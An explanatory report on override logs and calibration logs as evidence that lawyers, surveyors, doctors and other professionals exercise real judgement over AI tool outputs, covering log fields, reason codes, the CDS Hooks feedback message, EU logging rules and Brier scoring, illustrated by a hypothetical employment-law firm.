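# Override and calibration logs as evidence of accountable AI use in professional advice

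## What override and calibration logs are, and where the practice comes from

An override log records what an AI tool recommended in each case, what the professional did with the recommendation, and why. A calibration log pairs each probability stated by the tool or a person with what later happened. Lawyers, surveyors, financial advisers, auditors and doctors now prepare some of their advice with AI tools, meaning software that produces a recommendation, estimate or draft, and they remain answerable for the result. A firm can use the two logs to check its own work, and may need them when a client, a regulator or a court asks whether a person really exercised judgement.

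### What a signature leaves open

A client cannot tell from a finished letter of advice whether the lawyer who signed it spent an hour testing the AI tool's reasoning or signed without reading it. National Law Review's *Attorney Accountability Is the Missing Layer in Legal AI* (2026) argues that legal AI tools generate text but offer no standard step for review, approval and attribution, so a firm's system cannot distinguish an AI draft from a result that an attorney has validated. The article proposes an "attorney approved" layer, which would record who approved the text and when, but not how the attorney reached that decision.

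Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain the gap in causal terms. They class a human as "in the loop" when the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A mandatory sign-off meets this test however routine it is, because the definition does not require people to read what they sign. Baum and Laux add that two people in identical positions can differ in whether they form their judgement independently of the system or through it. Legal Futures' *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer's duty* (2026) raises the same worry about lawyers, who may be personally accountable for conclusions they did not work out themselves.

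Unchecked work is sometimes discovered. In *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement*, Sawhney, Storey and Bagust cite a public database that by early 2026 listed more than 1,300 cases worldwide, typically involving AI-generated material submitted to a court, often with invented citations. Invented citations are easy to expose because anyone can look them up. Bad advice to settle a winnable claim can't be exposed that way, so the count doesn't show how often professionals sign that kind of judgement unchecked.

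In *AI Wrote It. You Signed It. Now What?*, Chiarelli and a colleague at a large international consulting firm describe how that firm handles AI. It tightly restricts which AI tools staff may use, but it does not properly train the partners who sign off client work in what their sign-off now requires. Nobody consistently asks when junior staff used AI or how they checked the output. The two writers suspect that this is the most common pattern in large professional services firms, but that is a guess from experience, and the account comes from one insider.

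### The terms, with an example

A hypothetical employment-law firm handles 500 matters in a year. For each one, its AI tool estimates the client's chance of winning and recommends contesting or settling. The firm's lawyers accept 440 recommendations and override 60. Of the 500 matters, 200 reach a decision and 300 settle.

An override is a professional's decision to reject or materially change what the AI tool recommended. An acceptance is a decision to use the output without material change. If the tool recommends settling a claim, a lawyer who contests it has overridden the tool, while one who settles but rewrites the tool's draft letter for tone has accepted the recommendation. The two can look alike in a computer file. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed protocol for work shared between people and AI agents, uses "override" more widely, for any modified version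 that a human approves. It therefore needs an extra flag to show whether the person refined the agent's decision or replaced it, because the records are otherwise identical in structure. Some cases are hard to classify under either definition (for example, a lawyer could settle as recommended but on quite different terms), and a firm has to decide in advance how to classify them.

The nearest thing to an official definition of an override log comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to log when a human reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. Read literally, that would give the law firm a log with 60 entries, while a log that also covers acceptances would have 500. The longer log is more useful because the override rate is overrides divided by all outputs on which the professional made a decision,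 so nobody can calculate it from the overrides alone. The longer log also contains the missed errors, which are wrong outputs that a professional accepted. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's output despite evidence against it, produces such errors. Elsewhere in the same guidance, the ICO comes close to describing the longer log when it asks organisations to log human review decisions and the considerations behind them.

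Accepting an AI output can take as much skill as overriding it. Sawhney and colleagues describe an AI summary of a lease that misses how an unusual break clause affects the client. The surveyor has to decide whether anyone can rely on the summary, and they regard that decision as the advice itself. An override may also be a mistake, so it counts as appropriate only if an independent reviewer or the later outcome shows that it was right.

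Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide to decision-making from the Behavioural Insights Team, says that someone who claims to be 80% sure should be right roughly 80% of the time. Checking this requires a log of many cases with a probability written down for each, because people rarely remember their original estimates accurately once they know the outcome.

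"Calibration log" is a working term with no settled legal meaning. The software documentation for Bernstein, a program with components that route and judge tasks, uses it for a log of every probability those components give, alongside the eventual yes-or-no outcome. Other organisations keep the same kind of record without calling it that. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* describes how the grant-maker began in early 2016 to record numerical forecasts of events that bore on its decisions, so that staff could later check how well calibrated they had been. Anyone who writes "calibration log" into a contract or a disclosure request should define it there.

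### System log, decision record and evidence

People often use "the log" for records that differ a good deal in what they can support. A system log is an automatic record of what the software did. For the law firm, it might hold the time of each query, the model version, the text of the output and when a lawyer clicked "accept". Chiarelli thinks such records are of little use on their own, because knowing that a particular tool or version ran on a particular date reveals almost nothing about the judgements anyone made. *Stay traceable*, a guide for researchers who use AI, calls for prompts, model names, version numbers and dates, but also for an account of what was done, why, and what someone verified. Software can capture most of the technical details unaided, but not a lawyer's reasons.

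A decision record covers what the person did. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, uses the term for the record of how one unsettled claim received a status. A claim is "unsettled" when neither inspection nor the mechanical application of an agreed rule decides it, as with whether to contest a dismissal claim. Brandes observes that organisations usually keep the inputs to such decisions and the outcomes, but less often the step in between. A good record of that step lets a reader explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, work through it again (or see exactly why that is impossible) and challenge it. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post about clinicians' overrides on a European Commission discussion site, sets a similar standard. It says the record should include the alternatives the clinician considered, the parts of the AI output that the clinician accepted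 or modified, and what remained uncertain. It calls a rationale that gives only the conclusion a "label".

An override log is in effect a collection of decision records, one for each output. Surveyors already have a working model in the written decision about an output's reliability. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), the profession's standard on AI, requires a named surveyor to accept responsibility for that decision.

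The split between the two kinds of record often follows EU law's distinction between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The provider largely decides what the software records, but only the deployer's staff can explain their decisions. EU law also treats logging and human oversight as separate duties, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out, so even an excellent system log may show nothing about a firm's oversight.

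What an override or calibration log can prove depends on the question. Suppose a court wants to know whether a human could have stopped an automated action. A plain system log shows that the action ran, but not whether anybody had the authority and enough time to stop it. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, uses this example to argue that a log's existence does not by itself establish such a finding, even if nobody has altered the log. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of AI agents, makes a related distinction. It treats logs as by-products of running software and reserves the term "audit record" for records that an organisation governs with rules on retention, access, integrity and accountability.

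Decision records can also fail as evidence. A false record passes every mechanical check that Brandes devised, because the checks can compare its fields only with one another, not with what happened. Other records are meaningless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that most of the free-text reasons for overrides in two Saudi hospitals were meaningless characters such as "CCCC". And a truthful, detailed record may describe a bad decision. Brandes distinguishes fidelity (whether the record is true) from merits (whether the decision was right), and requires only the first for a record to be sufficient.

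### Why a firm needs both logs

The law firm can use an override log to show that its lawyers departed from the tool 60 times and gave reasons, but the reasons alone do not show whether they were right to do so. *Knowing What You Know* (2026), a paper on the value of human reviewers, warns against assessing individuals from data on their reviewing behaviour without also collecting outcomes, because such data rank overconfident reviewers too highly. Without outcomes, a reviewer who overrides quickly and firmly can look like an expert even when the overrides are wrong.

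*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, which distinguishes refined decisions from replaced ones, has the same problem. It interprets a high rate of replaced decisions as a sign that the agent is reaching the wrong decision, which follows only if the humans were right. If they were wrong, the same pattern of overrides points to a problem with the humans, and a firm that adjusts its tool to match them will make the tool worse.

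Professionals can be far more confident than they are accurate. In a study described in a Behavioural Insights Team guide, nine physicians made over 1,500 diagnoses concerning pneumonia and stated how sure they were. When they were 80% sure, they were right only about 20% of the time. By comparison, it rained about 80% of the time when US weather forecasters gave an 80% chance of rain. The guide attributes the difference to feedback, which forecasters get within hours and doctors get much later, if at all. That is plausible, but the two jobs differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Even if the physicians had written careful, sincere reasons for every diagnosis, a reader might have noticed nothing wrong.

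The outcomes in a calibration log must also come from outside the review. *Knowing What You Know* describes a model that estimates the probability that a human will confirm an AI prediction about a business's accounts. On businesses not used in training, its estimates differed from the actual confirmation rate by about four percentage points on average. The model is well calibrated, but only to whether reviewers approve a prediction. If reviewers confirm wrong predictions, its estimates stay accurate even though the accounts contain errors.

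A calibration log covers many cases, but professionals must often answer for a single one. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, gives the example of doctors, who may have to show that they were not negligent in a specific decision, perhaps by demonstrating that nobody could have made a better one with the information available. If a client sues over one of the firm's 200 decided matters, an excellent record over all of them would not show that the firm handled that one without negligence. For that, the firm needs the matter's entry in the override log, written at the time.

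### Where the practice comes from

Professionals were recording overrides and scoring probabilities long before they had language models. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and doctors can override the warning and give a reason. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these overrides and the reasons for them. The oldest study used data from late 2000.

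Banks faced the same problem with models that rate borrowers. SAMA's *Overrides* (2006), a rule from the Saudi central bank that no longer applies, required banks to "identify overrides and separately track their performance". The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has the same requirement and also requires banks to keep estimated default probabilities together with realised default rates. These two requirements are probably the closest precedent for one firm keeping both an override log and a calibration log.

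The calibration log comes from weather forecasting. In 1906, W. E. Cooke wrote that a forecaster's confidence or doubt "forms a very important part of the prediction" (quoted in lecture slides from CUSO, a network of Swiss universities). Historians long treated Cooke's work as the first to deal explicitly with uncertainty in forecasts, but *The early history of probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) reports that parts of the rationale were older. By 1920, the US Weather Bureau's office in Roswell, New Mexico, was issuing numerical probabilities for the Pecos Valley. In 1950, Glenn Brier proposed what is now called the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes.

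The US National Weather Service began including a probability of rain in its public forecasts nationwide in 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, describe the programme and some of its problems. Officially, the forecast gave the probability of at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a point in the forecast area, which in practice meant the official rain gauge. Many of the almost 700 forecasters they surveyed had other definitions in mind, and a forecaster estimating the chance of a different event will probably give a different number. Murphy and Winkler also ran an experiment in Great Falls and Seattle on how computer-produced guidance affected forecasters' own probabilities, an early version of the question the law firm faces with its tool.

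The programme produced a record of scored forecasts. *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, a review written for statisticians, calls this record unique because it contains very large sets of forecasts evaluated in detail. Professional advisers should expect slower progress, because a client who takes advice to settle never finds out what the tribunal would have decided, whereas a rain forecast doesn't affect the weather and can be checked against a gauge by the next day.

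## What an override log should contain and how it is captured

### One decision from start to finish

Suppose one of the law firm's 500 matters is an unfair dismissal claim against a retailer, which wants to know whether to contest the claim or settle it. The lawyer reads the file, estimates the chance of winning, then runs the AI tool, disagrees with its recommendation and advises the retailer to contest. The table shows a completed log entry for this matter. For each field, the right-hand column gives a question the firm could not answer if the field were blank.

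| Field | Entry | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should the retailer contest or settle? | What decision did the output bear on? |
| Inputs | Claim form, contract and dismissal letter, as saved on 3 March | Did the tool have the facts that mattered? |
| Tool and version | Case-assessment tool, version 4.2, firm's standard prompt | Which other matters might have the same fault? |
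| Lawyer's first view | Contest, 60% chance of winning (3 March, 10:05) | Did the tool change the lawyer's mind? |
| Output and stated confidence | Settle, 35% chance of winning (3 March, 10:12) | What exactly did the lawyer accept or reject? |
| Action | Override, by the lawyer in charge (3 March, 11:30) | Who decided, and did they follow the tool? |
| Reason | Code: tool lacked information. Text: "The tool did not have the minutes of the disciplinary hearing, which record the manager's answer to each allegation." | Why did the lawyer depart from the tool? |
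| Reviewer | Second partner read the minutes and agreed (4 March) | Did anyone else test the decision? |
| Final advice | Letter of 5 March: contest, 55% chance of winning | Did the client receive the advice that the lawyer had settled on? |
| Later outcome | Client won (added 9 February the next year) | How did each estimate compare with what happened? |

The inputs explain this override. The tool did not have the minutes of the hearing when it recommended settling. If the entry left out the inputs and the reason, a later reader might conclude that the tool reasons badly about dismissals, when in fact the lawyer had a document that it lacked. Clinicians, too, often have information that their tools lack. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied notes from 30,000 patient encounters that an AI product had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimate that over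 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support, though they add that these changes are not necessarily inaccurate.

If a firm discovers that version 4.2 of its AI system misreads a certain kind of contract clause, it can find the affected matters only if every log entry names the version. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed system for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, treats it as a gap if a log lacks the system's identity, the time, the output, the operator's identity, risk flags, a reference to the input or a link to the version. The list doesn't include the reason for an override, the final advice or the later outcome.

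*ComplianceAtlas* also checks separately whether a person can disregard, override or reverse an output. A lawyer reverses an output by undoing an action already taken on it, for example by withdrawing a letter. The firm should give the reversal its own dated entry and leave the original entry unchanged, because a log that anyone can rewrite without a trace is weak evidence.

Somebody has to come back to fill in the outcome field, in this case 11 months later. For the 300 matters that settle, they should enter "settled, no decision", because a blank could also mean that nobody checked.

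### Acceptances and the professional's first view

The most direct evidence for logging acceptances comes from Kenya. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on a panel of physicians who reviewed 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics that used an AI tool in 2024. The tool gave actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. A log that recorded only overrides would have left out all 67.

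The clinics' records included the clinicians' initial notes as well as the final ones, so the reviewers could also count cases in which the notes improved. In 118 encounters, the final notes fully dealt with a risk present in the initial notes. In 917 encounters (62%), the clinicians changed nothing. Without the initial notes, a reviewer could not have told whether a sound treatment plan came from the clinician or from the tool.

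A log also has to record which parts of an output the professional accepted. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial in Kenya, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs from cases in which the tool had flagged a clinician's notes as incorrect or harmful. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged 716 of these decisions unjustified, and in at least 484 of those the clinician had followed some or all of the advice. The experts also rated about 92% of the outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, so the problem was probably often that clinicians left out good advice, which a log with only "accepted" and "overridden" would not show.

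Recording the professional's view before the output appears makes the tool's influence measurable. Suppose the law firm's lawyers had done this in all 500 matters. Their first view matched the tool's in 380 matters and differed in 120. They kept their own view in 60 of those 120 and switched to the tool's in the other 60. The firm still has 440 acceptances and 60 overrides, but it now knows that the tool changed the choice between contesting and settling in at most 60 matters. The true number may be lower, because some lawyers might have changed their minds anyway on a second reading.

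Probabilities allow a finer measure. In the retailer's case, the lawyer began at 60%, the tool gave 35% and the lawyer ended at 55%. The lawyer therefore moved 5 points out of a possible 25, or 0.2 of the way. Researchers who study advice-taking call this fraction the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (tool's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the lawyer kept their original figure, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted the tool's. The weight is undefined when the lawyer and the tool start from the same figure. A single weight means little, but an average over many matters would show how far each lawyer tends to follow the tool.

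The first view is useful only if the lawyer records it before seeing the tool's output. Software can enforce this order by hiding the output until the lawyer has entered a view. Recording a view takes time, and a lawyer who knows that the tool's answer is coming may not think hard. A firm could ask for first views in a random selection of matters and get most of the benefit. It should not let lawyers choose the matters, since they might pick the ones where they feel surest.

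### When the output is a draft

Many AI tools produce a draft letter, lease summary or clinic note, which the professional edits without explicitly accepting or rejecting it. If a log's only categories are "accept", "edit" and "reject", it records a corrected comma and a reversal of the advice alike as edits. A firm can separate these edits with the usual test for an override, which is whether the edit materially changed what the tool recommended.

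Software can measure how much text changed, but this doesn't show whether the advice changed. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* uses a typical measure, "percentage edited", which is the smallest number of character changes needed to turn the draft into the final text, divided by the length of the longer document. Suppose an AI tool drafts a 3,000-character letter containing the sentence "You should not accept the offer." A lawyer who deletes "not" and the space after it changes four characters, or about 0.13% of the letter, and reverses the advice. Another lawyer might rewrite most of the letter in house style without changing the advice.

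*MindCopilot* (2026), a paper on how people write with language models, found that several standard measures of edits can fail to show how much a change matters. Character counts give a corrected fact, such as a temperature, no more weight than a trivial spelling change. Measures that count shared runs of words can miss a change in how strongly the text makes a claim.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 AI-drafted notes with the final versions, word by word, and found 1,804 changes, grouped into 713 edited passages. Most passages concerned clinical facts, with 40% involving tests, procedures or other orders and 27% involving medication. Only 29 passages (4%) changed how certain the note sounded, for example from "due to" to "likely due to". Adding "likely" turns a stated cause into a probable one, which could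 matter a great deal if the patient later sued. The eight people who sorted the passages agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so a firm should not expect its staff to classify edits consistently without practice.

Percentages can also mislead when their denominators differ. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) examined a business form that a professional completed from an AI draft. About 20.5% of the professional's answer text matched the draft, but only 7.9% of the draft's answer text survived into the submission, though both figures describe the same editing. The comparison also had to exclude the form's questions and instructions, because 26% of the completed form's ten-word sequences also appeared in the blank form. Law firms have the same problem with standard clauses, which would appear in a letter whether or not the firm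 used AI.

Comparing a draft with its final version cannot show why someone changed it. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found clinical, legal and workflow reasons for edits. Clinicians who had to document more complex reasoning and faced closer scrutiny over billing and liability reported more work correcting and rewriting drafts. Some of their edits may therefore reflect legal caution more than faults in the tool.

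A workable solution is for software to keep the full draft and the final text, and for the professional to explain only the material edits. A suitable unit for this is Jeong and colleagues' "atomic edit", the smallest textual change that comes from a single intention. If a lawyer changes the advice from "settle" to "contest" and rewrites three paragraphs to match, that is one edit with one reason. Jeong and colleagues sort edits by whether they change clinical content, whether the model's inputs support the change, and whether it reflects a personal preference. The law firm could similarly record whether each material edit changed the advice, whether the tool had the information behind it, and whether another lawyer would have made it.

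### Coded reasons and free text

A log can collect reasons as menu codes, free text, or both. Codes are quick to enter and easy to count, but they can be uninformative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found that staff selected no reason for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which records only that somebody overrode the alert. About four-fifths of the overrides therefore had no usable reason. Most free-text reasons were meaningless characters, but they added little to the problem because staff entered free text in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

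People often choose "other" instead of giving a specific reason for an override. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a 2013 study of drug-interaction alerts, primary care staff chose "other" for 98 of 496 overrides and typed an explanation for only 18.

A menu of override reasons can also omit the one a user wants to give. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Its override menu offered "other" and four specific options, all of which were next steps, such as "will review chart". In 98 free-text comments, doctors gave reasons that the menu lacked, including that they disagreed with the recommendation or that the patient could not tolerate the drug. Someone who counted only the menu choices would have thought that most of these doctors were postponing the decision.

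The most developed list of override reasons comes from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2024) collects reasons from 30 articles and 150 more reasons from six health systems and software suppliers, and sorts them into six broad domains. The table pairs a real reason from each domain with a hypothetical equivalent for the law firm.

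| AHRQ domain | Reason from a health system or study | Possible equivalent at the law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Does not apply to the patient | "Patient already had therapy" | The parties have already settled |
| Wrong time or wrong recipient | "I have not yet seen the patient" | The lawyer has not yet interviewed the client |
| Disagreement over the evidence | "New evidence supports therapy of this type" | A recent appeal changed the legal test |
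| Concern about health outcomes | "Benefit outweighs risk" | Settling would invite similar claims |
| Patient's preferences or values | "Cultural concerns" | The client wants a public ruling |
| Not convenient or feasible | "Cost concerns" | The client cannot pay for a hearing |

The domains transfer to law quite well, but a firm that uses generative AI would need to add to them. The taxonomy classifies the reasons people give and leaves faults in the software or its data to a later investigation. The retailer's lawyer needed the code "tool lacked information", and a lawyer who finds an invented citation needs "output is false". Boxwala and colleagues also built the taxonomy mainly from menu options and did not formally validate it, so it may omit reasons that people could previously express only in their own words.

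The taxonomy's labels were too long and abstract for a busy clinician's screen, so Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025) wrote short versions for its 28 subcategories (one more than in 2024) in *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*. Some have a blank that the software developer fills in beforehand, so "Contraindication" might become "Contraindication: gastrointestinal bleeding". In the data format their advisers preferred, however, the clinician would see the specific reason but analysts would receive only the general code. The law firm can avoid this loss by storing the code and the lawyer's own sentence in the same entry.

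No health system had piloted the subcategories when the 2025 report appeared, so their effect on the quality of reasons is unknown. A few experts interviewed by Boxwala and colleagues speculated that people choose a reason more carefully if they believe somebody will read it, and otherwise click the first option. The report suggests not asking for a reason where nobody has a good use for it. Demanding reasons can also change what people decide, which is another argument for asking sparingly.

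For most firms, the best compromise seems to be a short list of codes plus one sentence of free text for each override. The sentence should be mandatory when the code is "Other". When the professional accepts the AI's output, a note of what they checked is usually enough.

### What the CDS Hooks feedback message records

Health software already has a standard message for reporting what a user did with a recommendation. HL7, a standards body for health data, publishes CDS Hooks, which lets an outside service display advice inside a patient record system. The advice appears as a "card". When the user acts on it, the record system can send the service a feedback message with these fields:

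- the card's identifier (required);
- the outcome, either "accepted" or "overridden" (required);
- the identifiers of any suggestions that the user accepted (required for an acceptance);
- the override reason, as a code, a comment or both (optional);
- the time of the action (required).

If the law firm's tool used this format, the message for the retailer's case would contain an identifier, "overridden", the code for missing information, the lawyer's sentence and the time, 11:30 on 3 March. The firm could use such messages to count overrides and sort them by reason, but they contain much less than the full entry. The message has no field for who acted, so the firm could not use it to compare lawyers or show that a qualified person had decided. "Outcome" here means what the user did with the card, and the message does not include what later happened to the patient or client.

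Ignored cards produce no message, partly because the user might still act on them later. The service therefore has no record of whether the user read the card and moved on or never noticed it. One card can also generate several messages, so anyone who calculates an override rate has to remove the duplicates first.

Records of accepted suggestions contain especially little detail. Strickland (2021), in *AcceptedSuggestion Enhancement Request*, asked HL7's developer community to let the message include what the user did after accepting a suggestion. In the example given, a tool suggests a broad category of diagnosis and the doctor picks a specific diagnosis from it, but the message reports only that the doctor accepted the suggestion. HL7's *CDSHooks Feedback*, the data model for the draft version 3.0.0, still includes only the accepted suggestion's identifier. It adds a requirement that any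 override reason contain a code or a comment, but a user can still override without giving a reason.

### The "interaction-trace gap"

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that logs usually record the wrong kind of event. Most cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, but according to the paper, many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do what, or from oversight that nobody carried out. It calls the missing information the interaction-trace gap and proposes a minimum record with six elements. The examples below are hypothetical ones for the law firm.

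| Element | What the law firm might record |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | A partner hands the decision to a junior lawyer |
| Declared and observed system role | Firm policy calls the tool a second opinion, but lawyers use it as the first |
| Oversight checkpoints | The second partner reviews the advice on 4 March |
| Repair episodes | A lawyer notices a wrong date in the output and corrects it |
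| Grounding signals | The documents that support the tool's estimate |
| Final decision ownership | The name of the lawyer who answers for the advice |

The retailer's entry already covers most of these. A comparison of the tool's declared and observed roles would be a useful addition, but it requires multiple entries. If the firm calls its tool a second opinion but most entries have no first view, the tool may in practice be giving the first opinion.

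The paper also argues that system-level logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 of the EU's AI Act for high-risk work shared between people and AI, but this legal claim is harder to accept as it stands. The article requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and names three purposes for the logs. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reads the article's list of minimum contents as binding only remote biometric identification systems. For all other systems, each designer has to derive the fields from the legal text, as *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) observes. A European logging standard may eventually settle the matter, but its draft was still out for public comment in August 2026.

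The evidence for the six elements is also thin. The paper applies them to an invented hiring process and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. These examples illustrate how the record would work, but they cannot show whether keeping it helps firms catch more errors.

### What a vendor's export leaves out

When a firm buys an AI tool, the vendor's audit export will usually supply only part of the override log. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up Langfuse, an open-source logging tool, in about 32 hours of staff time. The company could then inspect the inputs, outputs, delays and costs of its AI system. However, its logs identified the customer organisation that used the system but not the individual who checked the result. Fixing this would have meant changing how users log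 in, and might have raised privacy problems.

*Traccia* (2026), a logging platform, goes further by adding a review step that records the approval decision, the reviewer's identity and any comments. This comes closer to a decision record, although it has the same weakness as any sign-off. The platform also removes sensitive information before records leave the system. That protects clients, but it could delete a fact the lawyer relied on, so the firm needs its own copy of the inputs.

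Even a simple measure may be missing for most cases. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the vendor's figure for words retained was available for only 960 of 7,545 notes. In those notes, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes unedited. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A reader cannot tell from these figures alone whether a doctor who changed little received good drafts or barely read them.

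An export also covers only what happens inside the vendor's software. If a lawyer copies a draft into a word processor and reverses the advice there, the vendor's record ends with the original draft. The firm will normally have to supply the first view, the reason, the final letter and the later outcome. A matter number in both sets of records lets the firm join them.

Before signing a contract, a firm should ask for a sample export from one complete case and try to fill in the ten fields from it. It can also cite an existing benchmark. *Agentic process evidence* reports that a standard for AI systems from OWASP, a software security organisation, requires audit logs of security-critical actions to record the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the decision.

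### A version for a small practice

A spreadsheet with one row per output is enough for a practice with two lawyers, provided that the practice saves the inputs, the output and the final advice in the client's file. The columns could be the matter and question, the tool and version, the date, the action, the reason, the name of the person who decided, and the outcome. Outputs that could not affect the advice, such as corrected spelling, need no row.

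Acceptances need rows too, but they can be short. An entry such as "Checked both cases cited, read the contract" takes a few seconds to type and records more than a tick in a box. Surveyors can use the same column for the written decision on reliability that their professional standard already requires.

Recording first views and getting second reviews take more work. The practice could ask for a first view in every tenth matter and keep second reviews for advice where a mistake would be serious. A lawyer who works alone and has no colleague to ask should leave the reviewer's name blank rather than enter their own.

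On plausible assumptions, the log takes little time to keep. Suppose the practice handles 100 matters a year and overrides the tool in 12 of them, the same rate as the larger firm. If an acceptance takes one minute to log and an override takes five, the log will take about two and a half hours a year, plus the time to look up outcomes.

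## What a calibration log should contain and how it is scored

### Turning "a strong case" into a claim that can be scored

Each entry in a calibration log needs a claim that events will prove true or false, a date, a rule for deciding which it was, and a probability. The retailer's lawyer could write, "There is a 55% chance that the tribunal will dismiss the unfair dismissal claim in full, in a judgment dated by 30 June next year." If the lawyer had written only that the retailer had "a strong case", nobody could score the entry, because one reader might take it to mean a 60% chance and another 90%, and if the retailer lost, the lawyer could still maintain that the case had been strong.

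The rule has to cover outcomes that are hard to classify as a win or a loss. The tribunal might uphold the claim but award almost nothing, the employee might withdraw, or an appeal might reverse the judgment. The firm could count a withdrawal without payment as a win and any finding of unfair dismissal as a loss, and ignore appeals. Other rules would work too, provided the firm writes its rule down before the judgment arrives. The choice also affects comparisons with outside figures. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) counts a dismissal that ends a case as a loss for the plaintiff even if the grounds were purely procedural, so a firm with a different rule would get a different win rate from the same cases.

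Lawyers who rely on memory tend to overstate their success. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 US lawyers with a case heading for trial to name the minimum result they would regard as a win and estimate their chance of achieving that or better. After the cases ended, about 66% of the lawyers said they had met their goal, but only 57% had met the goal they originally stated.

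Other professions can rewrite their advice in the same way, as in these hypothetical examples.

| Vague advice | Claim that can be scored | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyor: "The flat should sell quickly" | The seller will exchange contracts by 30 June at £300,000 or more | The signed contract |
| Auditor: "The debt looks recoverable" | The customer will pay at least 95% of the invoice by 30 September | The bank statement |
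| Doctor: "Probably pneumonia" | The radiologist will report pneumonia on tomorrow's chest X-ray | The radiologist's report |
| Financial adviser: "Your savings should last" | The portfolio will be worth at least £200,000 on 31 December next year, after planned withdrawals | The year-end valuation |

The rewritten claims are narrower than the advice. An X-ray can miss pneumonia, and next year's valuation is weak evidence about whether savings will last 30 years. The adviser's log will therefore show how well the adviser forecasts one-year valuations, but the client is paying for longer-term advice.

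### What each entry records

A calibration log has one row for each stated probability, so the retailer's matter produces three rows. In the outcome column, 1 means the client won and 0 means the client lost.

| Stated by | Chance of winning | Fixed at | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer in charge, first view | 60% | 3 March, 10:05 | 1 | 0.1600 |
| Tool, version 4.2 | 35% | 3 March, 10:12 | 1 | 0.4225 |
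| Lawyer in charge, final advice | 55% | 5 March | 1 | 0.2025 |

All three rows share the claim, the rule, the resolution date and a matter number that links them to the override log. The software log in Bernstein has four fields: the kind of decision, the probability, the outcome (empty until known) and the time. These are enough to calculate a score but not to identify which model version made the predictions.

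Leaving out who stated each probability can make much of a data set unusable for comparing individuals. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) wanted to compare AI models with individual dermatologists. They had 318 suitable cases, each with diagnoses from three dermatologists, but the published data combined the three lists without marking where each one ended. They could reconstruct the separate lists for only 78 cases, which were harder than average.

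The log should include questions the AI tool declined to answer. Otherwise, a tool that refuses the hardest questions will look better than it is. For this reason, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 language models on four-option questions, scored each refusal as a random guess made with 25% confidence. The law firm could enter its usual win rate instead of 25%.

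A tool may also give different answers to the same question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) documents this problem in models that are now outdated. The firm should log the answer the lawyer saw, because if lawyers can run the tool five times and log the answer they like best, the log measures their choices as much as it measures the tool.

### The Brier score of the 200 decided matters

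To keep the arithmetic short, this example rounds the tool's estimates in the 200 decided matters to four levels, so the retailer's 35% becomes 50%. A real log should be scored on the exact figures.

| Tool's stated chance | Matters | Wins | Observed win rate | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 36 | 72% | 11.70 |
| 70% | 80 | 52 | 65% | 18.40 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 10.00 |
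| 20% | 30 | 6 | 20% | 4.80 |
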